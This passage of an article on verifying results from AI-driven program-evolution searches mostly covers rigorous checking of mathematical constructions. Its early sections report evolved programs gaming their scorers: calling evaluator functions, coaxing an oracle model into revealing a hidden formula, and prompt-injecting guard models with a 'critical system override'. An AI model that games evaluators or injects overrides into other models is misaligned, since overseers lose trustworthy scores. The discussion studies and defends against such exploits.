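Some gaps are simpler. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in limited memory. The evaluator didn't check that the size of a program's selection matched the memory budget. OpenEvolve, the open version of AlphaEvolve that the researchers used, also allowed edits to code that was supposed to stay fixed. The researchers added the size check, corrected the affected programs and ran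 them again. In one search, they discarded a program from iteration 1,264 that had exploited the gap and went back to one from iteration 1,073.

A scorer can also supply the important values itself. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs compete to train a small language model quickly. They may change any part of the code, but the evaluator restores its own training data, test data and error measure when it runs them, so changes to these have no effect.

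Whether using the scorer counts as cheating depends on what is being claimed. The exploiting programs in the cloud-scheduling task searched the running software for the evaluator's functions, used them to score several answers and kept the best. A program in AlphaEvolve's search mode may also score millions of constructions and keep the best, which is legitimate because the claimed result is the construction itself. The scheduling programs would have to work later without the evaluator, so their scores were misleading.

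### The function-guessing game

Georgiev and colleagues met the same problem in a game where AlphaEvolve's programs could call other language models. The task was to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess and paid for information:

- 1 unit for the function's value at one point
- 10 units for a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that knew the function
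- 10 units for any question to another language model that did not know it, with the option of running code from the reply

The functions ranged from simple linear ones to very complicated ones, and the game ended after five wrong guesses. In a parallel experiment, programs could only look up values and had no access to language models.

At first, as the researchers had hoped, the programs queried the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, collected the answers along with some values, and prompted the second model to write a search program to find the exact formula.

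The trouble came from the cost of scoring. To keep programs from specialising in one type of function, the researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions. This took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so they could afford only a very cheap model for that role. They told it to answer simple questions and never reveal the function completely, but if a question was worded the right way, it would sometimes begin its reply by stating the formula, as in "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". The best programs came to specialise in getting the oracle to do this quickly.

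A limit check would not have caught this. A program that looks up ten values, sends the oracle three questions and buys one search program earns 950 units for a correct guess. A program that gets the formula from a single question earns 990. Both totals are possible under the rules, and both programs submit a correct function. Someone has to read the exchange with the oracle to tell them apart.

The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". Each answer could now carry only one bit of information, so the oracle could no longer state the formula. But a rambling or confused reply also counted as "yes", even when the correct answer was "no".

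The new version closed the loophole and worked better, but its scorer was too noisy to reward good questions consistently. The cheap oracle often gave wrong answers, especially for complicated functions and difficult questions, and the second model didn't always write good search programs. The evolved program still beat the versions without access to language models, but it was less reliable than the researchers had hoped. They suggest using better models for the calls.

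A noisy scorer can push a search towards manipulation. In a second experiment, cheap language models played three guards in a logic puzzle, each with its own rule about when to tell the truth. A program could ask two yes/no questions before choosing a door, and the best door was worth $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that in theory wins $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models couldn't reliably follow its convoluted questions.

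Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The programs then began telling the guards to ignore their roles, a technique labeled prompt injection in AlphaEvolve's own notes. A message announcing a "critical system override" brought the average to the full $110. The correct strategy should earn exactly that amount, so the score looks right, but the final questions would fail against guards who kept to their rules.

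### Language models as critics and inspectors

Reading code and transcripts takes time, so several teams have given part of the work to language models. The interface studied by Bäuerle and colleagues includes a critique agent that examines the experiment's set-up before the search begins. Its prompt lists loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team encountered during development. Users can also run the starting program in a small local test and look at the scores and pictures it produces.

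The agent was good at finding common loopholes in advance, and participants said it helped them find flaws in their scorers sooner. New loopholes still commonly appeared once the search was running. A reviewer working from a list of known tricks is least likely to catch one that nobody has seen before, and participants described the loopholes as very hard to foresee. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for how well such tools work is limited.

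*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces Vesper, a system that evolves programs. After the scorer rates a candidate, a second model checks whether its code addresses the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper does not use flagged candidates as parents for new programs.

The evidence comes from one task, the 26 circles, with two runs for each setting. A cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, did all the inspecting. In half of the settings, the model writing the programs could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

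| Model writing the programs | Database | Share flagged | Best sum with inspector | Best sum without inspector, ignoring scores above 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

In the figures Ishibashi and colleagues report, ignoring scores above 3 after the run gave results at least as good as inspection in every setting. The figures therefore don't support their conclusion that inspection improved the results with the stronger model. Ignoring scores above 3 also can't discard a genuine solution, because the circles' areas limit any genuine sum of radii to 2.877.

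The results do support the narrower claim that the stronger of these two models produced more exploits. Without inspection, the stronger model's programs scored above 10 billion, while the cheaper model's best score stayed below 2.636. This comparison doesn't depend on the inspector's judgement.

An inspector could still be useful when false scores are more plausible. In the guessing game, no upper limit on the score would have distinguished 990 from 950, but a model that read the programs' questions might have noticed their purpose. Two runs on a task with an easy upper limit are not enough to judge how well an inspector would work in such cases.

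The paper doesn't report how often the inspector rejected a valid program. This matters a great deal in a search for records, because a model that judges whether code looks like an honest attempt may reject the most original candidate. The paper lists hard-coded expected outputs as a sign of an exploit, but a program that contains only the coordinates of 26 circles may hold a good packing. Programs behind genuine discoveries can also look odd. FunSearch's priority function for admissible sets compared positions by their remainders on division by 4, and the researchers didn't know why until they studied the results.

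The order of the steps affects whether anyone can notice such a mistake. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a training process for machine-learning agents in which a language model screens each program before it runs. The screen was meant to stop exploits such as shuffling the sample answer file and submitting it as a solution. Flagged programs receive a reward of −0.5 without being run, so a good program rejected by mistake never gets a real score. Vesper runs the scorer first, so a researcher can go back to a flagged candidate with a high score.

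Inspectors can also examine more than the code. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and has two language models judge whether each agent's improvement is genuine. The judges see recomputed scores, which files the agent read and wrote, and how it called the evaluator. They classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. With a log of calls to the evaluator, inspectors would see the trick in the cloud-scheduling task even if the code disguised it.

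When the claim is about a construction, an inspector's flag is best treated as a reason to check the construction itself, not as proof that the result is wrong. To check a packing of 26 circles, a separate program needs to compare 325 pairs of circles and 104 distances to the walls. If no circles overlap and none crosses a wall, the packing is valid even if the code looks suspicious.

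## Recomputing the result without rounding or sampling

Cap sets and grid points involve only whole numbers, so a computer can check them exactly. Many other problems involve integrals, distances, or conditions that must hold at infinitely many points. For these, a scorer usually rounds its numbers, tests a sample of points, or tolerates small errors. Any of these shortcuts can let an invalid solution score well, so a researcher has to recompute a surprising score without the shortcut before believing it.

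### Functions that fool numerical integration

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve had a leak of this kind. Take a non-negative function f and slide a copy of it sideways by a distance t. The integral of f(x)f(x + t) measures how much the two copies overlap. The problem is to keep this overlap large at every shift from 0 to 1, relative to the square of the area under f. It asks for the smallest constant C such that

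min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx ≤ C (∫ f(x) dx)²

for every such f. Mathematicians had already proved that C lies between 0.37 and 0.411, and any function with a ratio above 0.37 would raise the lower bound.

The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their scorer estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score.

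The function f(x) = 1 + M sin²(10πx) on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how this can happen. If the scorer estimates the area from the values at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it gets 1, because the sine is zero and f equals 1 at all ten points. The true area is 1 + M/2. With M = 2, the estimate is half the true area, and because the ratio divides by the area squared, the score is four times too high if the overlap is correct. With M = 100, it is 2,601 times too high.

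This function would gain nothing if the scorer also used the same ten points to compute the overlap, because at those points it equals the constant function 1. An exploit has to fit the details of the scoring code, and selection by score favours functions that do. A finer grid doesn't remove the problem, because a program can replace 10π with 1,000π if the scorer uses 1,000 evenly spaced points.

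Interval arithmetic is one way to close the loophole. The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds outward at every step, so the true value always lies between them. On each tenth of the interval, f ranges from 1 to 1 + M, so with M = 2 the area is between 1 and 3. A sound scorer has to divide by the square of the upper limit, 3, which penalises the function for the uncertainty. If the scorer cuts the interval into 1,000 pieces, the limits tighten to 1.98 and 2.02 and the penalty nearly disappears.

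Tao's blog post of 5 November 2025, *math discovery at scale*, describes a related approach in which the researchers often let AlphaEvolve choose how finely to divide a function. This worked well as long as the scorer allowed conservatively for the resulting error.

### Why step functions are safe

Georgiev and colleagues would now attack the overlap problem with step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. They used them for several related problems, including one about the autoconvolution of a non-negative function f, defined as g(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx. The problem asks how large the ratio

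∫ g² / (∫ g × max g)

can be. It can't exceed 1, and it would equal 1 only if g were flat wherever it wasn't zero.

If f is a step function, a computer can find this ratio exactly. Let the steps have width h and heights v_0, v_1 and so on. At each multiple of h, g equals h times a sum of products v_i v_j in which i + j is fixed. Between neighbouring multiples, g is a straight line, because the overlap between two steps of equal width changes at a constant rate as one slides past the other. The largest value of g must therefore be at one of the multiples. A segment with end values a and b contributes h(a + b)/2 to ∫ g and h(a² + ab + b²)/3 to ∫ g², so no sampling is needed. Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers, each of which is exactly a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so the calculation can avoid rounding too.

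A single step of height 1 and width 1 makes g rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0. Then ∫ g = 1, max g = 1 and ∫ g² = 2/3, so the ratio is 2/3.

The previous lower bound was 0.88922. Novikov and colleagues reported a 50-step function that gave 0.8962, and other researchers then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. After a longer run, AlphaEvolve found a 50,000-step function that gave 0.961. Georgiev and colleagues describe this function and its autoconvolution as highly irregular and difficult to plot.

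This function looks as suspicious as the false records in the overlap problem, but its irregularity can't cause errors in an exact calculation. A function with 50,000 unrelated heights is still a valid function, and the formulas take every height into account. Irregularity is a reason to check how the scorer computed its integrals, and it counts against a result only if the scorer approximated them.

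Georgiev and colleagues expected more steps to raise the bound further. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that this has since happened. They run EinsteinArena, an open platform where AI agents can submit solutions to mathematical problems, read the scorers' code and build on one another's work. One agent reached 0.9622 with 100,000 steps, and another reached 0.9626 with 400,000.

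The paper's appendix also shows how easily an exact method can contain a loophole. It gives the score as a ratio of plain sums over the values of g at the multiples of h, which treats g as a row of flat steps instead of sloping lines. A single step then scores 1, although its true ratio is 2/3. The printed formula never gives less than the true ratio, because a² + b² is at least 2ab for any neighbouring values a and b of g. The scoring code presumably uses the correct formula, or any agent could have topped the leaderboard with one step.

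### Conditions tested at a sample of points

Sampling can also hide a broken condition. One EinsteinArena problem asks for a polynomial of degree 69, with coefficients all 1 or −1, that minimizes the largest absolute value on the unit circle in the complex plane. The scorer evaluates the polynomial at about a million evenly spaced points and divides the largest absolute value among them by √71. The true peak may lie between two points, so the score can be lower, and therefore better, than it should be.

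A short calculation bounds the error from sampling. The terms of the polynomial turn at rates from 0 to 69 as the point moves around the circle, so the polynomial can change by at most 1 + 2 + … + 69 = 2,415 per radian. Every point on the circle is within about 0.00000314 radians of a sampled one. The true maximum can therefore exceed the sampled one by at most 0.0076, which adds at most 0.0009 to the score. Agents lowered the record from 1.34093 to 1.28093, so the true score is at most 1.2819 and the improvement is real. If the scorer added this margin, it would never report a score below the true one, apart from rounding error.

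A second EinsteinArena problem, connected with the prime number theorem, is harder to repair. An agent submits up to 2,000 whole numbers k with weights f(k), and the sum

Φ(x) = Σ f(k) ⌊x/k⌋

must not exceed 1 for any x ≥ 1, where ⌊x/k⌋ means x/k rounded down. The scorer tests 10 million random values of x between 1 and ten times the largest k. Φ changes only at whole numbers, so a full check of that range would test each whole number once. If the largest k were a million, the range would contain about 10 million whole numbers and the random draws would miss about 37% of them.

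The scorer also doesn't check values of x beyond the range. The weights have to satisfy Σ f(k)/k = 0, which makes Φ periodic, but the period is the least common multiple of all the submitted numbers and may be far too long to check. The agents' best score is 0.99490, up from 0.92129. This is below the proved limit of 1, so comparing it with the limit doesn't show whether the record is valid. It may well be, but proving it would take an argument that covers every x.

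Random samples cause another problem when the score is an estimate. In a three-dimensional version of the Kakeya needle problem, the aim is to overlap long, thin prisms so that their combined volume is small. Georgiev and colleagues estimated that volume by Monte Carlo sampling, which scatters random points and counts how many land inside. If a scorer reuses the same points for every candidate, a program can shape its prisms to avoid them. If it draws new points each time, some candidates' estimates will be too low by chance. Suppose that 1,000 candidates have the same true volume and that the estimates typically err by 1%. The smallest estimate will then be about 3% too low on average, and the search will pick that candidate.

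Rescoring the winner with many new points removes most of this bias. In the two-dimensional version, which aims to minimise the combined area of triangles or parallelograms, the researchers computed areas with a geometry library and then checked the constructions with random or dense regular sampling. Two methods with different weaknesses are less likely to make the same error.

### When almost equal counts as equal

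Some problems require two quantities to be exactly equal, which a scorer that uses rounded numbers can rarely confirm. In the polygon problem in Tao's post, every vertex needs four others at the same distance from it. The scorer used rounded numbers, so it accepted tiny differences in distance, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing vertices almost on top of each other.

Suppose the scorer tolerates a difference of one billionth. Eight vertices can all pass the test if they form two clusters of four, some distance apart, with the vertices in each cluster within half a billionth of one another. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any vertex to the four in the other cluster differ by at most half a billionth. The polygon can even be convex if each cluster lies along a slightly curved arc. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because the clusters can shrink to match it.

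If the coordinates are fractions, a program can compare squared distances exactly, and the clusters fail at once. But a genuine solution might need irrational coordinates, which this scorer couldn't accept. A researcher could instead keep the tolerance during the search and require the vertices to be at least, say, 0.01 apart. This rules out the clusters, but anything the search finds is only a candidate until somebody proves that an exact solution exists nearby.

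Touching cylinders pose a similar risk. The task is to arrange infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that every pair touches, which means that every two axes are exactly 2 apart. For axes through points p and q with unit directions u and v, the distance is

|(p − q) · (u × v)| / |u × v|.

When two axes are almost parallel, the top and bottom of this fraction are both close to zero, so rounding errors dominate. If the angle between the axes is 10^−15 radians, errors of 10^−16 in u × v can change the computed distance by about 10%. A search could therefore find a bundle of nearly parallel cylinders that seem to touch when they don't. Squaring the equation and multiplying out the denominator avoids the division but creates a different loophole, because two exactly parallel axes then satisfy 0 = 0 however far apart they are. A scorer therefore needs a separate rule for parallel axes, since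 at most three parallel cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another.

For this problem, Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by the number of touching cylinders, but they found that a continuous score based on distances made the search faster and more successful. Such a score rewards near misses, so the final arrangement still needs a strict check.

### Turning an approximate arrangement into a proof

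Inequalities are easier to confirm than equalities because an object may satisfy them by a margin. Small errors then don't change whether the inequalities hold, and a researcher can often replace an approximate solution with a nearby exact one.

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions became a proof through exact calculation. The researchers placed the centres of the outer spheres at distance 2 from the origin, so that each touched the central sphere. For each pair of centres less than 2 apart, they added the shortfall to a penalty. A penalty of zero would mean a valid arrangement, but floating-point calculations often can't reach exactly zero. Georgiev and colleagues found that a penalty below about 10^−20 was small enough for them to convert the arrangement into an exact one.

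The exact version is a list of 593 non-zero points with whole-number coordinates. Novikov and colleagues prove that the points give a valid arrangement by means of a lemma:

Let C be a finite set of non-zero points whose smallest pairwise distance is at least their greatest distance from the origin. If we move each point along its ray from the origin until it is at distance 2, the unit spheres centred at the new points all touch the unit sphere centred at the origin, and no two of them overlap.

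The spheres touch the central one because their centres are at distance 2 from its centre. To show that they don't overlap, take two different points x and y in C. By assumption, |x − y|² is at least as large as both |x|² and |y|². Expanding the square gives

2 x·y = |x|² + |y|² − |x − y|² ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x| |y|.

The last step holds because the smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. After the move, the squared distance between the two centres is

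|2x/|x| − 2y/|y||² = 8 − 8 (x·y)/(|x| |y|) ≥ 8 − 4 = 4.

The centres are therefore at least 2 apart, which is enough for two spheres of radius 1.

The lemma allows the points to have slightly different lengths, which makes whole-number coordinates practical. Few points with such coordinates lie on any given sphere, and moving the points exactly onto one would usually introduce square roots. With the lemma, a checker needs only the squared lengths of the 593 points and the squared distances between their 175,528 pairs, all of which are whole numbers.

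The two-dimensional version, with coins around a central coin, can be checked by hand. The points (100, 0), (31, 95), (−81, 59), (−81, −59) and (31, −95) form a rough pentagon. Their largest squared length is 10,042 and the smallest squared distance between them is 13,786, so five coins fit. Six coins also fit, but this lemma can't prove it with whole-number points. If six directions are all at least 60 degrees apart, neighboring directions must be exactly 60 degrees apart. The points would then have to form a regular hexagon, whose corners can't all have whole-number coordinates. A rigid arrangement like this needs a certificate with exact irrational numbers.

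### The record of 604 spheres

The record in 11 dimensions is now 604. It stood at 582 for about 40 years, until a mathematician raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025, and agents on EinsteinArena then found arrangements of 594 and, by April 2026, 604. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) gives the same sequence from 592 onward. The table in Cohn and Li's *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024) lists 868 as the best upper bound.

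The agents' results came to require more precision than the scorer had. Standard floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, and just below 2 they are about 2 × 10^−16 apart. If the distance between two centres were 10^−20 less than 2, the scorer would therefore round it to 2, and an invalid arrangement could get a perfect score. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes how the team had to improve the scorer overnight while agents were trading the top position. Bianchi and colleagues eventually raised its precision to 80 digits.

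One agent had found a promising arrangement whose spheres still overlapped slightly. Another used a least-squares method to reduce the penalty to about 10^−50, then noticed that most of the inner products between vectors were close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, and set them to exactly those values. This produced an exact arrangement of 594 spheres. The proof needed exact values because a small enough overlap would have passed the scorer even at 80 digits.

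The arrangement of 604 has a description short enough to check largely by hand. Number the coordinates 0 to 10 and let e_i be the unit vector along coordinate i. Pair up the first eight coordinates as (0, 6), (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 7). In the last three coordinates, take the vectors

u_1 = (2, 1, 2)/3, u_2 = (2, −2, −1)/3, u_3 = (1, 2, −2)/3,

which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The 604 centres are of four kinds:

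| Form | Number |
| --- | --- |
| ±2e_i, for the first eight coordinates | 16 |
| Four entries of 1 or −1 and the rest 0, for 30 particular choices of four positions | 480 |
| ±e_a ± e_b ± √2 u_j, where (a, b) is one of the four pairs | 96 |
| √2(±u_i ± u_j), for two different u's | 12 |

Every vector has length 2, so two spheres don't overlap if the inner product of their centres is at most 2. Most of the inner products are whole numbers, which a program can compare with 2 exactly. The others involve the square root of 2, which appears only when a vector of the second kind meets one of the last two kinds. Of the 30 sets of positions, 24 include one of the last three coordinates, and each of those 24 sets contains at most one member of any pair. The inner product is therefore at most 1 + 2√2/3, or about 1.943, which is far enough below 2 that rounding can't bring it above 2.

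A small overlap doesn't guarantee that a valid arrangement exists nearby. *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026) describes an attempt to go beyond 841 spheres in 12 dimensions. For vectors of length 1, the inner product of any two can be at most 0.5. The researchers found 842 vectors whose largest inner product was 0.5009, which put the closest two 59.94 degrees apart instead of the required 60. The researchers have not managed to remove the overlap. A scorer with a tolerance of 0.001 would have reported a new record.

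### Fast scorers and slow ones

Exact arithmetic is slow, and a search may need to score millions of objects. Georgiev and colleagues faced this trade-off in a problem about the uncertainty principle, which limits how far a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into frequencies) can both be concentrated near zero. A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric and both f and its transform are negative at zero, the product of their A values is at least some constant C. A test function gives an upper bound on C.

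The test functions were polynomials multiplied by a bell curve, chosen so that each function was its own transform. The scorer had to find where the polynomial last changed sign. The team explored a fast floating-point version of the scorer, which they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable version that used exact fractions.

The fast scorer is risky because AlphaEvolve was choosing double roots, points where the polynomial touches zero without crossing it. A simpler polynomial, (x − 1)(x − 10)², last changes sign at 1 and only touches zero at 10. If the second factor becomes (x − 10)² − 10^−12, the polynomial dips below zero in an interval two millionths wide around 10, and the last sign change moves from 1 to just over 10. The bound depends on the square of that position, so the true value is now about 100 times worse, but a scorer that treats tiny negative values as rounding noise will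 still report 1. With exact fractions, Sturm's theorem, a standard algebraic procedure, counts the roots in any interval without having to look for the dip.

AlphaEvolve's best function, with 12 double roots, gave a bound of 0.3216. This improved on the earlier 0.32831, but other mathematicians had already announced 0.3102 in unpublished work. In a related sphere packing problem, where the functions must meet similar sign conditions, the researchers could define the scorer only with extended precision and exact fractions.

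A scorer can also be conservative without computing everything exactly. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can go around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path by listing its position at certain times. A scorer that checked only those times could miss the sofa passing through a wall at some time in between. According to Tao's post, the scorer counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

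A scorer can account for the sofa's motion between two listed times by limiting how far it can move. If no point moves more than 0.001 relative to the walls, any point at least 0.001 from every wall at the first time stays inside until the next. The scorer discards all other points. This undervalues every sofa slightly, but a program can recover most of the loss by listing more times. With this conservative scorer, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the optimal shape. It also found new designs for variants such as a three-dimensional sofa, where a rigorous score counts only the volume that provably stays inside.

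Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up the scorer itself for MAX-4-CUT, which brings a different danger because a check can get faster by skipping cases that matter. The original check is slow because there are 4^19, or about 275 billion, ways to assign the 19 nodes of the record gadget to four groups. Their final brute-force check would have rejected any gadget that the evolved checker had wrongly accepted. A good gadget that the evolved checker wrongly rejected would never have reached the brute-force check, but they would then have missed a discovery rather than reported a false one.

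For very large arrangements, even a fast program can't compare every pair. The best-known arrangement in 48 dimensions, which *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) takes as its starting point, has 52,416,000 spheres and so about 1.4 quadrillion pairs. Its centres are the shortest non-zero vectors of a lattice, a regular grid of points in which the difference between any two points is also in the grid. So the difference between two of the shortest vectors can't be shorter than they are, which is the condition in the lemma for the 593 spheres.

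### How tolerance affects circle-packing records

When top scores differ only many decimal places out, a seemingly negligible tolerance can decide which system holds the record. This has become an issue in packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii.

Suppose a scorer for packings of 26 circles lets any two circles overlap by up to ε and any circle cross a wall by up to ε. If every radius in a valid packing grows by ε/2, each pair overlaps by at most ε and each circle crosses a wall by at most ε/2. The packing still passes, and the sum of the radii rises by 13ε. If every radius in any passing packing shrinks by ε, assuming none is smaller than ε, the circles no longer overlap or cross the walls, and the sum falls by 26ε. The tolerance therefore raises the best possible score by between 13ε and 26ε, which is between 0.000013 and 0.000026 when ε = 10^−6.

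The published records are closer together than that. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's sum as at least 2.635. Bianchi and colleagues list it as 2.635983085, and by May 2026 no agent on their platform had beaten it. Ishibashi and colleagues reported sums of 2.63599 for Vesper, which is about two millionths higher even after allowing for ordinary rounding. Vesper may have found a slightly better packing, but a tolerance of 1.5 × 10^−7 would be enough to produce the same difference.

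Comparisons between papers are risky for the same reason. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. The researchers ran two open competitors under matched conditions but relied on published results for AlphaEvolve. That is reasonable when the differences are large, but a difference in the last few decimal places means little unless the same checker has rescored both objects. Published scores may also have too few digits for a close comparison. A packing with a sum of 2.6358 beats the 2.635 printed in AlphaEvolve's paper, but it does not beat the packing that AlphaEvolve actually found.

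The subtraction of ε also gives a simple repair. A researcher can shrink every radius slightly, write the coordinates and radii as exact fractions, and check that

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)²

for every pair. The squares remove the need for square roots, so the check involves no rounding. If the shrunken packing still beats the old record, the tolerance no longer matters.

EinsteinArena requires a new leader to beat the old score by a minimum amount, partly so that floating-point differences can't change the ranking. This rule does not close loopholes in the scorer, because a program that exploits a tolerance can improve its score by more than the minimum.

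A tiny improvement can still be reliable. Agents on the platform improved the record for 21 circles in a rectangle from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255, and a tolerance of about 3 × 10^−8 could account for the whole gain. They also improved a record for spreading 50 points over a sphere, where the score is the smallest distance between two points, from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. The two gains are about the same size, but any 50 points on the sphere are a valid arrangement, so no tolerance for overlaps can inflate the second score. The only possible numerical error is in computing the distance, which standard floating-point arithmetic gets right to about 15 decimal places.

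## When the problem statement or the expected answer is wrong

An exact recomputation catches errors in the scorer, but not errors that people made earlier, when they wrote down the problem or worked out the expected answer. In the coin tray example, the nine centres pass every exact test because nobody wrote down that the coins must stay inside the tray.

To find an error of this kind, a researcher looks for the condition that the surprising result depends on. They drop the stated conditions one at a time, add the ones that seemed too obvious to write down, and see when the answer changes. They then ask whether the person who posed the problem intended that condition, state the problem with and without it, and prove what they can about each version.

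### The de Bruin–Sharma problem

One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve is about polynomials. A polynomial of degree n has n roots, counting repeats, and n − 1 critical points, where its derivative is zero. Suppose the roots z_1, …, z_n sum to zero, and call the critical points ξ_1, …, ξ_(n−1). The problem is to find every pair of non-negative numbers (α, β) for which

Σ |ξ_k|⁴ ≤ α Σ |z_j|⁴ + β (Σ |z_j|²)²

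holds for all such polynomials. These are the feasible pairs. A single polynomial rules out every pair that makes the right-hand side too small for it, so AlphaEvolve searched for polynomials that ruled out as much as possible. The score was minus the area of the pairs in the unit square that survived.

The researchers thought they knew what would survive. De Bruin and Sharma had conjectured that the pair ((n − 4)/n, 2/n²) is feasible, and other mathematicians later proved it. For n = 5 this pair is (0.2, 0.08). It makes the two sides equal whenever all the roots are real. Two more feasible pairs follow from the elementary inequalities

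Σ |z_j|⁴ ≤ (Σ |z_j|²)² ≤ n Σ |z_j|⁴.

Starting from (0.2, 0.08), we can use the second inequality to exchange 0.08 of β for 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 of α, which gives (0.6, 0). We can use the first to exchange 0.2 of α for 0.2 of β, which gives (0, 0.28). Every pair above and to the right of the lines joining these three pairs is also feasible, and the researchers believed that no other pairs were.

AlphaEvolve couldn't cut the region down that far. On the β axis, the smallest value it did not exclude was ((n − 2)⁴ + n − 2)/(n²(n − 1)²). On the α axis, it matched the expected (n − 2)/n for even n, but for odd n it reached only (n³ − 2n² + 3n − 14)/(n(n² + 3)). For n = 5, these formulas give 0.21 and 0.543, instead of the 0.28 and 0.6 the researchers had expected.

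Readers can check both numbers by hand. The polynomial (z − 3)²(z + 2)³ has derivative 5(z − 3)(z + 2)²(z − 1), and (z − 1)⁴(z + 4) has derivative 5(z − 1)³(z + 3).

| Roots | Critical points | Σ\|ξ\|⁴ | Σ\|z\|⁴ | (Σ\|z\|²)² | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3, −2, −2, −2 | 3, −2, −2, 1 | 114 | 210 | 900 | If β = 0, α is at least 114/210 ≈ 0.543 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 84 | 260 | 400 | If α = 0, β is at least 84/400 = 0.21 |

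The surprising result here fell short of the expected score instead of beating it. If the researchers had been right, the best possible score for n = 5 would have been about −0.948, but the true optimum is about −0.957. When a search stalls just below its target, the search usually looks weak, and often it is. AlphaEvolve reached only 0.938 on a prime number problem that the researchers had deliberately disguised, although a known construction gives 0.9926. The construction shows that a better score was possible, so the shortfall there came from the search. But for de Bruin–Sharma, nobody had a polynomial that ruled out a pair such as (0.58, 0). If no known object reaches a target, the target is only a guess and should be doubted as much as the search.

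### The condition that the researchers overlooked

Georgiev and colleagues found the explanation by looking at the polynomials. The roots of each one had to sum to zero, and the researchers had not taken this into account when they worked out the expected region.

To rule out every pair on the α axis below 0.6, a polynomial needs five real roots of equal size (or a rotated copy of such a set). But five numbers that are each r or −r can't sum to zero unless r is zero. With an even number of roots, half can be r and half −r, which is why AlphaEvolve confirmed the expected value for even n. Complex roots of equal size can sum to zero for odd n, as the roots of z⁵ − 1 do, but the critical points of that polynomial are all zero, so it doesn't rule out any pairs. On the β axis, the expected value would need a polynomial with exactly one non-zero root, and its roots can't sum to zero. AlphaEvolve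 had found the nearest substitutes, which balance two roots against three on the α axis and four against one on the β axis.

The condition was certainly intended, since it is part of the stated problem. De Bruijn and Springer proved in 1947 that without it, the smallest possible α is (n − 1)/n, or 0.8 for n = 5, which polynomials with five equal roots attain. The polynomial z⁴(z − 1), whose only non-zero critical point is 0.8, shows that β would have to be at least 0.4096. The researchers' 0.6 and 0.28 were therefore wrong with or without the condition, so the mistake was in the expected answer, not the problem statement.

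Mathematicians can sometimes cover both versions with one formula. *Circulants and critical points of polynomials* (2015) does this for a related inequality about squares:

Σ |ξ_k|² ≤ (1/n²) |Σ z_j|² + ((n − 2)/n) Σ |z_j|².

The first term on the right vanishes when the roots sum to zero. Writing the inequality this way makes that condition hard to forget, because anyone who uses the inequality has to decide what to do with the term.

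### Proving the smaller values

AlphaEvolve's polynomials prove that α can't go below 0.543 when β is zero, but they don't prove that 0.543 is feasible. Georgiev and colleagues therefore published the two new values as conjectures, whereas other AI systems had supplied proofs for some of the group's Kakeya constructions.

The proof, which settles the case n = 5, came soon afterwards. Georgiev and colleagues credit it to Quanyu Tang, while Zhang (2026), in *Kushel-Tyaglov's problem, sharp Schoenberg-type inequalities and majorization relations*, credits a joint paper by Tang and Zhang. The boundary of the feasible region runs straight from (0, 0.21) to (0.2, 0.08) and then straight to (0.543, 0), because the two polynomials in the table rule out everything below those lines.

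The same condition had already caused trouble in the research that led to the proof. In August 2025, Tang (2025), in *An interpolation approach to Schoenberg type inequalities*, stated that

Σ |ξ_k|^p ≤ ((n − 2)/n) Σ |z_j|^p

for every exponent p ≥ 2 when the roots sum to zero, and called the constant sharp. The example offered for this had an even number of roots. For n = 5 and p = 4 the constant is 0.6, which is not sharp.

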